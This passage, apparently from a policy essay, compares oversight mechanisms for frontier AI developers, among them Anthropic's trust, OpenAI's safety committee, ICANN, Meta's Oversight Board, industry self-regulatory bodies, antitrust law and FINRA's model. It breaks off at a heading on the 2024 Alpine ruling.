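Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, strengthening oversight in some ways and weakening it in others. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.2 gave the trust new powers over outside reviews. Under version 3.4, at least 200 employees are entitled to see a completely unredacted risk report, down from everyone with regular clearance. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information as reasons for the reduction.

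### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trustees choose most of the directors who vote on changes to the safety policy, but they can't veto a change themselves. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. It is designed to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special Class T share that lets it elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

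Suppose the trustees think Anthropic is about to release a model that would give too much help to someone growing a pathogen. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they cannot block the release or dismiss the chief executive. But they can replace the directors they elected, and the new majority could then do both. This is a great deal of power, but it is a slow way to stop a release that may be only days away.

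The trustees also have some direct powers under the safety policy. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model mainly because competitors' models already pose similar risks, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report, so the trust can block a release justified this way. Since April 2026, the trust can also demand an outside review of any risk report, and Anthropic needs its approval when choosing reviewers. But the board can amend the policy without the trust's agreement. If the board tried to remove these powers, the trustees would have to rely on their power to replace directors.

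That power has limits too. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust, as a failsafe in case the trustees misused their position, and that the required supermajority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that the stockholders could do this without the trustees' consent. It also points out that the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. The trust is supposed to protect the public's interests as well as the stockholders', but the public has no comparable right to enforce it.

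Anthropic's listing on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 changed the balance again. Its seven co-founders now control a single Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder still in the group has one vote on how to use that share. While all seven remain, four of them can therefore decide any ordinary shareholder vote.

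This arrangement protects the trust from new investors. A hedge fund that bought every share on the market could not elect a board majority to speed up releases. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the company warned investors in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests.

The trust's control of a majority of Anthropic's board seats also gives more power to the people the trust is supposed to check. Because of that majority, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. She is Anthropic's president and chairs its board, and her brother Dario is the chief executive.

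In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes from the listing documents that the founders and employees together can overrule Anthropic's trust. He expects the trust to run the company only after enough founders have left, and thinks it looks like a good corporate governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the trust checks outside investors more than it checks the founders.

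The trustees would also have to contend with Anthropic's bills. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, about four times its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic has a lot of cash, so a short delay would not ruin it, but a long pause would leave it paying for computers while sales suffered. No public dispute between the trustees and the founders has yet shown how the trust would behave under such pressure.

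### The OpenAI Foundation and two attorneys general

OpenAI's internal check has some legal backing from outside the company. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and later created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. When it wanted to restructure that subsidiary, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both supervise charities and can go to court if a charity's assets stop serving their charitable purpose.

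They let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025 on certain conditions. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26 per cent of the new company, OpenAI Group, and the right to appoint and remove its directors. The main terms on safety were:

- The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the Foundation's board. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it.
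- On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings as an observer.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors must not also be directors of the company.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

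The committee's power to go beyond OpenAI's thresholds is unusually strong. In the pathogen example, such a committee could refuse the release because the threshold itself was too lax.

The OpenAI Foundation's board has limited independence from the company it oversees. When OpenAI restructured, every member except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Having two Foundation directors who don't sit on the company's board is an improvement, but they can't outvote the rest.

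The Foundation also depends on OpenAI's success. The Foundation's stake, worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, funds its work on health and other causes. If a delayed release lowered the company's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $13 billion on paper. The Foundation's directors might reasonably think of the patients that money could help, even though the terms require the company's directors to set such considerations aside on safety matters.

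OpenAI's non-profit board had the legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman, but that authority did not help it when employees and investors opposed his dismissal. The attorneys general can enforce the legal terms, but they cannot make employees stay or investors keep funding the company after an unpopular decision.

Still, OpenAI can't quietly abandon these terms as Anthropic abandoned its pause pledge. An attorney general who learned that OpenAI planned to weaken the committee could object, and could sue if the change broke the agreement. But only voters in California and Delaware elect the officials who enforce the terms, and nobody outside OpenAI can require the committee to hear a complaint.

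### ICANN's review panels

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, has more experience of being overruled. This private non-profit in California decides, among other things, which domain endings, such as .com or .org, may exist and who runs them. Its decisions apply to the whole internet, so a company that loses a case cannot simply take its domain elsewhere.

ICANN's bylaws let anyone materially affected by a board decision request an Independent Review Process, in which outside arbitrators decide whether the board broke the bylaws or ICANN's articles of incorporation. The first case to reach a ruling concerned .xxx, a domain ending for pornography sites that ICM Registry applied to run in 2004. The board voted in 2005 to negotiate a contract but rejected the application in 2007, after several governments, including the United States, objected.

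ICM asked for a review in 2008, and in February 2010 a three-member panel ruled for it, two to one. The majority found that ICANN's board had already accepted in 2005 that ICM met the relevant criteria, and that going back on this was inconsistent with ICANN's duty to apply its documented policies neutrally and fairly. The panel rejected ICANN's argument that it should defer to the board's judgement, and assessed the board's conduct for itself.

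The panel also held that its ruling was only advisory, but ICANN still approved .xxx in March 2011. ICANN was then trying to persuade the world that it could govern itself without American supervision, and ignoring its first adverse ruling would have badly damaged that case. An advisory ruling can therefore change a decision when the body needs credibility. ICM also had a lot of money at stake and could afford a legal fight of about 20 months, which most people who object to a rule could not.

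### Powers over ICANN's budget and directors

The United States government gave up its special oversight of ICANN on 1 October 2016. Businesses, technical experts and campaigners who took part in ICANN's work had worried that its board would then answer to nobody, so they obtained new powers as part of the transition. Review rulings became binding, and ICANN began paying the arbitrators' fees. The bylaws also created the Empowered Community, made up of five groups representing internet address registries, country domains such as .uk, generic domains such as .com, individual users, and governments.

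ICANN's community can reject a budget or remove the entire board if at least four of its five groups support doing so and no more than one objects. A group can also start the process of removing a director it chose. If the community rejects a budget, a temporary one keeps essential operations running, so the community can reject a bad budget without shutting ICANN down.

ICANN's board cannot change the organization's most important rules, including those on independent review, without the community's approval. Of the bodies compared here, ICANN comes closest to having a check it cannot weaken on its own, because people outside its management have to agree first.

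The community did not reject a budget or remove the board in its first several years. The threat of doing so may have kept the board careful, or the threshold may have been too high for the groups to reach.

The dispute over .org in 2019 and 2020 shows how such powers combine with public pressure and law. The Internet Society, a non-profit, agreed to sell the registry that runs .org to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. Charities around the world that used .org addresses feared higher prices or censorship. They had reason to doubt that complaints alone would help, because ICANN had removed the limit on .org prices earlier in 2019 despite thousands of public comments opposing the change.

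This time ICANN had a contractual right to refuse the transfer of control, and opponents of the transfer pressed ICANN to use it. In April 2020 California's Attorney General, who supervises ICANN as a Californian charity, urged it to reject the sale and suggested that he might act if it did not. About two weeks later ICANN's board refused its consent, citing the registry's change from a non-profit to a for-profit business and the $360 million of debt the sale would have placed on it.

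ICANN's own board blocked the sale, not the review panel or the Empowered Community. It acted after campaigners had persuaded it and a public official had reminded it of his legal powers. It is impossible to say how much each contributed, but the earlier decision on prices suggests that comments without a legal threat were not enough.

An ICANN review panel can decide that the board broke its rules, but not that a policy is unwise. That limit would matter a great deal in AI safety. An equally independent panel that could only enforce an AI developer's framework could not help the people who fell ill in the pathogen example. OpenAI's committee can look beyond the rules, but it is much less independent than ICANN's panels.

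### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board hears appeals about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta created it after years of criticism that Mark Zuckerberg had too much power over what people could say online, and it began taking cases in October 2020. Its members include former judges, politicians, journalists and academics from many countries. A user whose appeal to Meta has failed can bring a case, and Meta can refer cases itself, but the board chooses which cases to hear. In 2023 users submitted about 400,000 appeals, and the board published a little over 50 decisions.

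Meta must follow the board's decision on whether a particular post stays up, unless doing so would break the law. It does not have to follow the board's wider policy recommendations, but has promised to answer them publicly within 60 days. On the scale of voice, a user therefore gets a binding decision on the post but only a reasoned reply on the rule that caused the dispute.

Meta's Oversight Board can order the company to remove a post but can only recommend that it suspend an account. In January 2023 Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence in a Facebook video, which Meta left up as newsworthy. The board ordered the video's removal and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts, so he could keep using them to reach the same audience.

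Meta has generally carried out the Oversight Board's binding decisions. By 2025 the board had also made more than 300 recommendations, and it counted about three-quarters of them as fully implemented, partly implemented or in progress. That is more than one might expect for advice a company can ignore, and some of it led to useful changes, such as telling users which rule they had broken. But the figure makes Meta's record look better than it is, because it counts unfinished changes the same as finished ones and small clarifications the same as major reforms.

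Meta pays for the board through a separate trust. It gave the trust $130 million in 2019 and in 2022 promised another $150 million. Meta cannot take back money it has already paid in, so it can't punish a single unwelcome decision by withholding the members' salaries. But the trust will eventually need more money, and the board's members and staff know that Meta decides whether to provide it. This may or may not affect their decisions.

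On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. Meta had asked the board for policy opinions on narrower questions, but it did not ask for one before making these changes. In April the board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and for not publishing an assessment of their effects on human rights. It recommended that Meta assess those effects and report on them, but it had no power to suspend the new rules in the meantime.

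Meta's Oversight Board could still overturn the company's decisions on individual posts under the new rules. But a panel that judges one post at a time can't restore a policy Meta had dropped. Similarly, an AI panel that could only withdraw individual chatbot answers would have little influence over the developer's threshold for pathogen risk.

### How the four checks compare

| Check | Who can bring a case? | Does its decision bind? | Who pays? | Who can abolish or weaken it? |
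|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Nobody outside; the trustees act on their own initiative | Yes on most board seats, but seldom on a model directly | Its share carries no right to profits, and trustees should have no financial stake | In 2023, a supermajority of stockholders; since the listing, founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | Nobody outside | Yes, including a halt to a release | The Foundation, whose wealth depends largely on OpenAI | OpenAI's boards could try, but the attorneys general could object or sue |
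| ICANN's Independent Review Process | Anyone whom a breach of the bylaws materially harms | Yes, since 2016 | ICANN pays the panel, and the parties usually pay their own lawyers | ICANN's board, but only with the Empowered Community's approval |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Users who have exhausted Meta's appeals, and Meta | Yes on posts, no on policies | Meta, through a trust | Meta, by letting the money run out |

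Anthropic and OpenAI have given their internal bodies power over more important decisions than Meta has given its Oversight Board. Halting a dangerous model could protect millions of people, while an Oversight Board ruling usually concerns one post. But outsiders can bring cases to the older panels. A user can appeal to the Oversight Board if Meta removes their post, and a business owner can seek a review if ICANN breaks its bylaws and harms their business. Neither Anthropic's trustees nor OpenAI's safety committee has to read a complaint from someone who thinks the company is exposing them to an epidemic.

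## Self-regulation without a government supervisor

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause partly because its competitors had not promised to do the same. If the leading developers had all made the pledge and could have punished any company that broke it, each would have risked less by keeping it. A self-regulatory organisation is an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members. Some answer to a government agency, as the one for American stockbrokers does, but the one that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning for AI would not.

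### Why rivals might police one another

Companies in the same industry often share a reputation. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, and other chemical companies came under suspicion, including those with good safety records. Few outsiders can tell a well-run plant from a badly run one, so each company has some reason to care how its competitors behave.

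Fear of government regulation is another motive. If an industry seems to have its problems under control, legislators may leave it alone or adopt rules it has already written.

But each company would prefer that the others pay for safety. Suppose ten AI developers share a reputation, and each can spend $10 million a year on a safeguard. Each safeguard adds $30 million to the value of that reputation, which the ten companies share equally. If all ten pay, each spends $10 million and gains $30 million. A company that stops paying saves $10 million and loses only $3 million, so it is $7 million better off whatever the others do. An association can prevent this free riding by imposing a penalty of more than $7 million on any member that stops, but it has to be able to detect the omission and willing to punish it.

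Companies with poor records may also join just for the label, since buyers who can't inspect a company may treat membership as a sign of quality. The label helps the companies with the worst records most, and if nobody checks on members, those companies can join without changing their practices.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after the Bhopal disaster. Members had to commit to codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and preparing for emergencies. In the programme's early years, members assessed their own progress, without compulsory outside inspections. The association could expel members that fell short, but it did not use this power.

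King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using a sample of 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They took emissions data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

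Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. Emissions fell across the industry during the period, but King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members, and some evidence that they improved more slowly.

Companies were not randomly assigned to the programme, so something else about the members may have slowed them down. The comparison would also understate the programme's effect if non-members copied the members' methods. But *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), a later study that used a different method, reached a similar conclusion. It estimated that members' plants emitted about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme.

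The same two researchers found that Responsible Care substantially reduced accidents. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its staff, whereas steady pollution mostly harms neighbours. If so, a voluntary AI programme might do better at stopping agents from damaging a developer's own systems than at reducing the risk to the public from pathogens.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

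American nuclear utilities set up a much stricter body after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. The presidential commission that investigated the accident urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations before the end of the year, and every company with a nuclear plant joined.

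*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how it worked. The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry. Teams of institute staff and experienced people from other utilities spent about two weeks at a plant, watching operators work and looking for bad habits as well as broken rules. They then rated the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

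Once a year the chief executives met in private and saw every plant's rating. An executive with a badly rated plant had to face the other executives, whose businesses it endangered. The utilities' mutual insurer also considered the ratings when setting premiums.

The institute still sometimes needed the government. For years it criticised Philadelphia Electric's management of the Peach Bottom plant, with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the company a scathing assessment, and within about a year the company's two top executives had left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the regulator had shown that it would shut a plant down.

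Emergency reactor shutdowns became far less common during the 1980s. The institute's share of the credit is unclear, because the regulator tightened its own rules over the same period and every American nuclear utility belonged to the institute, leaving none for comparison. The institute's inspections could also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, which neither the institute nor the regulator had noticed.

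The public could not see most of this. The institute kept its plant reports confidential so that staff would speak frankly, although it let the regulator read them. A campaign group sued to obtain the reports that the regulator held, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could withhold them. So although the utilities were accountable to one another and to the regulator, people living near a plant had to trust both without being able to check the reports themselves.

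AI developers would find this arrangement harder to copy. In the 1980s most utilities had a local monopoly, so they lost little by showing another utility's engineers how they ran their plants. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and an engineer from one who visited the other might learn something worth billions. The utilities also needed a federal licence to operate, whereas no American agency licenses frontier models.

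### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. According to the South African news site TechCentral, xAI was the only major frontier developer that was not a member in July 2026. Members share information about threats and vulnerabilities, and the forum publishes guidance on topics such as how to test models.

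Sharing information lets one developer fix a weakness that another has found. But the forum doesn't publish ratings of its members, and it has no known power to punish a member for a weak safeguard. That makes it more like the early Responsible Care program than the nuclear institute.

### Hassabis's proposal for a supervised body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body with more authority. The month before, the US government had put Anthropic's two most powerful models under export controls overnight. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that the company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. Hassabis called the episode a wake-up call.

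In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggests that the United States set up a federally overseen standards body, funded mostly by the industry. Any model that scored above certain thresholds on the body's chosen benchmarks would count as "frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were public. Developers would at first volunteer such models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States.

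The body would at first consult developers about the tests. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, so that companies could not train their models to pass them. It might also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

In the pathogen example, the body, overseen by a federal agency, would test how much help the model gave. It would also decide how much help was too much, instead of leaving that to the developer. Much would therefore depend on who ran the body. Hassabis's essay says only that the board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives, but Axios reports that he wants independent members to have a majority.

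Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, lists a surprising range of supporters. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called the proposal thoughtful. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar and still his adviser, usually opposes AI regulation but preferred this plan to direct government regulation. Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models.

The critics focused on the voluntary first stage. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs a safety research organisation, accepted the practical case for it but wanted a precise timetable for making the tests mandatory and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. TechCentral cites Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, who said a voluntary outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard" and observed that international bodies on banking and money laundering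 worked because non-compliance carried real penalties.

The proposal also gives foreigners little say. TechCentral points out that no African government would have a voice in a body that could decide which models reach its market. Kahn adds that a government building a model for its own military would have no reason to submit it, since it would not need access to American customers.

### The White House order that stalled

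For a few weeks the American government seemed likely to adopt something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that oversees financial markets, according to Eastland and Cook's *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that officials then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation.

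The order had stalled by 28 August (Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach as plans for self-regulating body reportedly*). Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* attributes the delay to Mark Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who took their concerns about an industry-funded regulator to President Trump. Musk had praised Hassabis's framework in July, so he may have objected to the details of the White House version or changed his mind.

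*Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) describes the choices in early September as two versions of a body that industry would run. The dispute was therefore not about whether to create a conventional government regulator, and losing the order mainly meant that the industry-run body would have no government supervisor.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

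Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began work on an AI standards body without a government supervisor. OpenAI confirmed the collaboration on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information reported that the companies planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

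Most of the details come from unnamed people, as reported by The Information. In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 relays them at length for Chinese readers and adds that the White House had told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

| Matter | What the companies reportedly plan | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
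| Tests before release | To support testing by third parties | Whether the authority would run its own tests, and how it would divide the work with the US government's testing centre |
| Incidents | Common rules for reporting safety and security incidents | Who would receive the reports |
| Existing promises | To turn voluntary commitments into requirements that someone can check | How strict the requirements would be |
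| Auditors | To certify outside auditors | Who would choose and pay them |
| Coverage | Models that pass benchmarks the authority sets | Who could join, and on what terms |
| Sanctions | Nothing reported | What would happen to a company that failed a test, refused one or left |

Meta, whose chief executive rejects a coordinated slowdown, and many developers of open-source models are not expected to take part in the first round. The standards could apply to them later if their models reached the threshold. But without a law, the authority would have no obvious way to make a company outside it submit to a test.

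The working group has discussed candidates for the top jobs, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. It had not yet approached everyone it discussed. Bipartisan leadership might help the body survive a change of government. Krishnan might not push for legal powers, since he had earlier told the Financial Times that there would "not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines.

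The people suggested for scientific adviser raise more specific conflicts of interest. Beth Barnes founded and runs METR, which evaluates both Anthropic and OpenAI, so she could end up advising on the certification of her own organisation. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints OpenAI's directors. Both have the expertise the job needs, and such conflicts are hard to avoid partly because so few people do. Strict recusal rules would reduce the problem.

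The plan's biggest gap is in sanctions. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out the body's enforcement powers. Suppose its tests found that a member's new model gave too much help with a pathogen, and the member released it anyway. The authority could publish the result, which would embarrass the company, or expel the company, which would then face no common rules. Because there are only three founding members, losing one would also badly damage the authority. The nuclear institute had dozens of members, as well as an insurer and a regulator that could make a bad rating expensive.

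A small membership makes free riding easier to detect, because three companies can watch one another closely, but it also makes it easier for them to agree on rules that suit all three. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. He also has an interest in the argument, because his company competes with theirs. Another sceptic, who had been involved in the Frontier Model Forum's work, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation to respond to public concern.

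As of early December 2026, the authority does not appear to have launched. A news aggregator reported a launch in October, but none of the three companies appears to have confirmed it.

The White House accord, a looser arrangement, now has deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it in September. It calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to oversee them, an outside assessment and a board committee to receive the findings. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

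The accord covers Meta, but no one has announced a penalty for missing the deadlines. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry to*, 2026) that such self-policing is "no substitute for hard law".

Fear of regulation may now be a stronger motive for self-regulation than it was in September. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Democratic victories in the November midterm elections made safety legislation more likely. Anthropic does not appear to support self-regulation to keep the government out, since Amodei has asked Congress to let the government temporarily halt the development of dangerous models. But a company that opposes government intervention could join the same body in the hope of delaying a law.

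### What competition law allows

A body run by rivals must also comply with competition law. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing almost automatically, but for most joint standards they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. A shared form for reporting incidents is probably safe. An agreement among developers to delay their next models is much riskier, because it holds back products that customers want.

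A safety motive may not protect a private body from US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers' society defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because antitrust law does not let an industry decide that competition itself is too dangerous.

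A lawsuit already alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google agreed to reduce the quality of their products and slow their improvement, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies can discuss safety. Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission warned that such requests could look like "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

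The Center for AI Safety suggests that the accord might serve as the antitrust waiver, because the accord says the companies will meet regularly to set standards. The accord could well make federal prosecution less likely. But the White House cannot amend the Sherman Act, and a promise from federal officials would not stop states or private companies from suing, so a secure exemption would need an act of Congress.

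Competition law can also punish a standards body whose members misuse it. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that shut off a boiler when its water ran low. Hydrolevel sold a rival device with a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the society's committee on the relevant safety code, and he and the committee's chairman helped draft a question to the society about such delays. The chairman then wrote the society's reply, which implied that the delay was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed it to customers.

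The Supreme Court held the society liable because the officials had acted with its apparent authority, even though the society had neither approved nor profited from the scheme. The Standards Authority would face a similar risk if an employee of one developer used a committee post to declare a competitor's model unsafe.

In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court refused to give companies that had packed a private association the legal protection they have when they lobby a government. The association, which worked on fire safety, was about to approve plastic tubing for electrical wiring in its model code, which many state and local governments adopted as law. Producers of steel tubing, the rival product, recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by four votes. Developers that packed an AI standards committee could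 expect the same ruling, even if California or the European Union went on to use the standard.

A 2004 statute gives some legal protection to standards organisations that have openness, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals procedure and decisions by consensus. Courts must weigh the benefits of a qualifying organisation's work, and the organisation can limit the damages it might owe. An authority controlled by three developers would probably have to admit other interests before it could qualify. The statute does not protect the companies that take part.

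All this gives excluded competitors considerable protection, but does less for people who think a standard is too lax. Competition law can sometimes help them. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. If AI developers agreed never to exceed a common safeguard, they might break the law in the same way. A weak minimum that left each company free to do more would be much harder to challenge.

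American law also lets private plaintiffs claim damages only for an injury to their "business or property". Hydrolevel could sue over its lost sales, but the people who fell ill in the pathogen example could not use the same law to claim for their illness.

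## Private rule-makers under government supervision

Competition law can stop AI developers from using a standards body against a rival, but it seldom helps people who think the standard is too weak. A supervising agency, which is a government body with legal power to approve, change or reject a self-regulatory organisation's rules and decisions, might help them. American stockbrokers have worked under such an agency for decades. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces their rules. Hassabis's proposal is one of several that would copy this arrangement for AI.

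### How FINRA makes a rule

A brokerage firm can't trade securities for customers without joining FINRA, so a firm that dislikes FINRA's rules has to leave the business, whereas a timber company that dislikes the Forest Stewardship Council's rules can move to another label. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. Its budget of $1.3 billion comes from industry fees and is almost as large as the SEC's, according to Mark Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*.

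FINRA's board has 22 seats: 11 for public governors, ten for industry governors and one for the chief executive. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a brokerage firm. FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board*, part of its by-laws, requires them to outnumber the industry governors. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors. The board appoints the other three and all the public governors from candidates that its own nominating committee puts forward, so the public has no part in choosing the public governors.

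Suppose FINRA wants brokers to keep records of the investment advice their chatbots give. Its staff draft a rule and estimate its economic effects, committees of member firms review the draft, and the board votes on it. FINRA may then invite public comments for a month or two, and it posts every letter online. It files the proposal with the SEC, which publishes it and usually takes comments for another 21 days. SEC staff typically ask FINRA to respond to these comments. The SEC generally has up to 240 days from publication to approve or reject the rule. Some changes can take effect as soon as FINRA files them, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them.

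The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them, though it rarely does. Outsiders who comment on the rules have no vote, but FINRA considers their comments and often gives a reasoned reply. The SEC, which has power over FINRA, reads the comments too, whereas no such body reads comments on an AI company's safety framework.

### How a broker appeals a penalty

FINRA can fine a broker, order it to repay customers, suspend it or expel it. A hearing panel decides first. The broker can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court.

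These appeals can take many years. New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026) recounts the case of Frank Black, who owned a securities firm in North Carolina. FINRA took four years to investigate him and impose sanctions of more than $70,000. The SEC took another four to decide his appeal, and a partial rehearing and second appeal took two more. The alliance, which campaigns against the power of federal agencies, was asking a court to cancel his penalties, so it chose a case that suits its argument. Even so, a ten-year process counts against a model whose supporters promise speed.

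Brokers can appeal a penalty they consider too harsh, but a customer who thinks FINRA was too lenient has no equivalent appeal. Customers can claim money from their own broker, with whom they have a contract, in arbitration run by FINRA. Someone harmed by an AI model they never used would have no such contract, so an AI version of this system would need a separate way for them to make claims.

### Critics on both sides

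Peirce (2017), in *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*, argues that FINRA is accountable neither to its industry nor to the public. Its members don't control the board, so it is no longer a true self-regulator. Yet it has broad governmental powers without the measures that hold government regulators to account. Peirce became an SEC commissioner the following year.

PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, makes a narrower complaint. Its *FINRA Governance Review* found that many public governors had joined the board after long careers in the securities industry, and that advocates for investors seldom did. Governors can share the industry's outlook even if they comply with the rule against current business ties. The review is several years old, but its description fits the 2026 board fairly well. The public governors include a former chief financial officer of Piper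 Sandler, an investment bank, and two former directors of the SEC division that oversees trading. The closest thing to a representative of ordinary savers is probably the general counsel of the Texas teachers' pension fund.

Critics have also objected that FINRA's board meets in private. FINRA responded by putting more information about the board online, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra's Board of Governors lacks transparency, critics say*.

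FINRA's history gives some reason to take capture seriously. In 1994 researchers noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq market rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, such as 1/8 or 3/8. This kept the gap between the buying and selling price at a quarter of a dollar or more, and investors paid the difference. The dealers belonged to FINRA's predecessor, which had failed to stop them. The SEC eventually corrected that body, requiring more public representation on its board, but only after outsiders had found the problem in public price data. AI developers' test results are seldom public, so a similar failure would be harder for outsiders to spot.

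### The 2024 *Alpine* ruling

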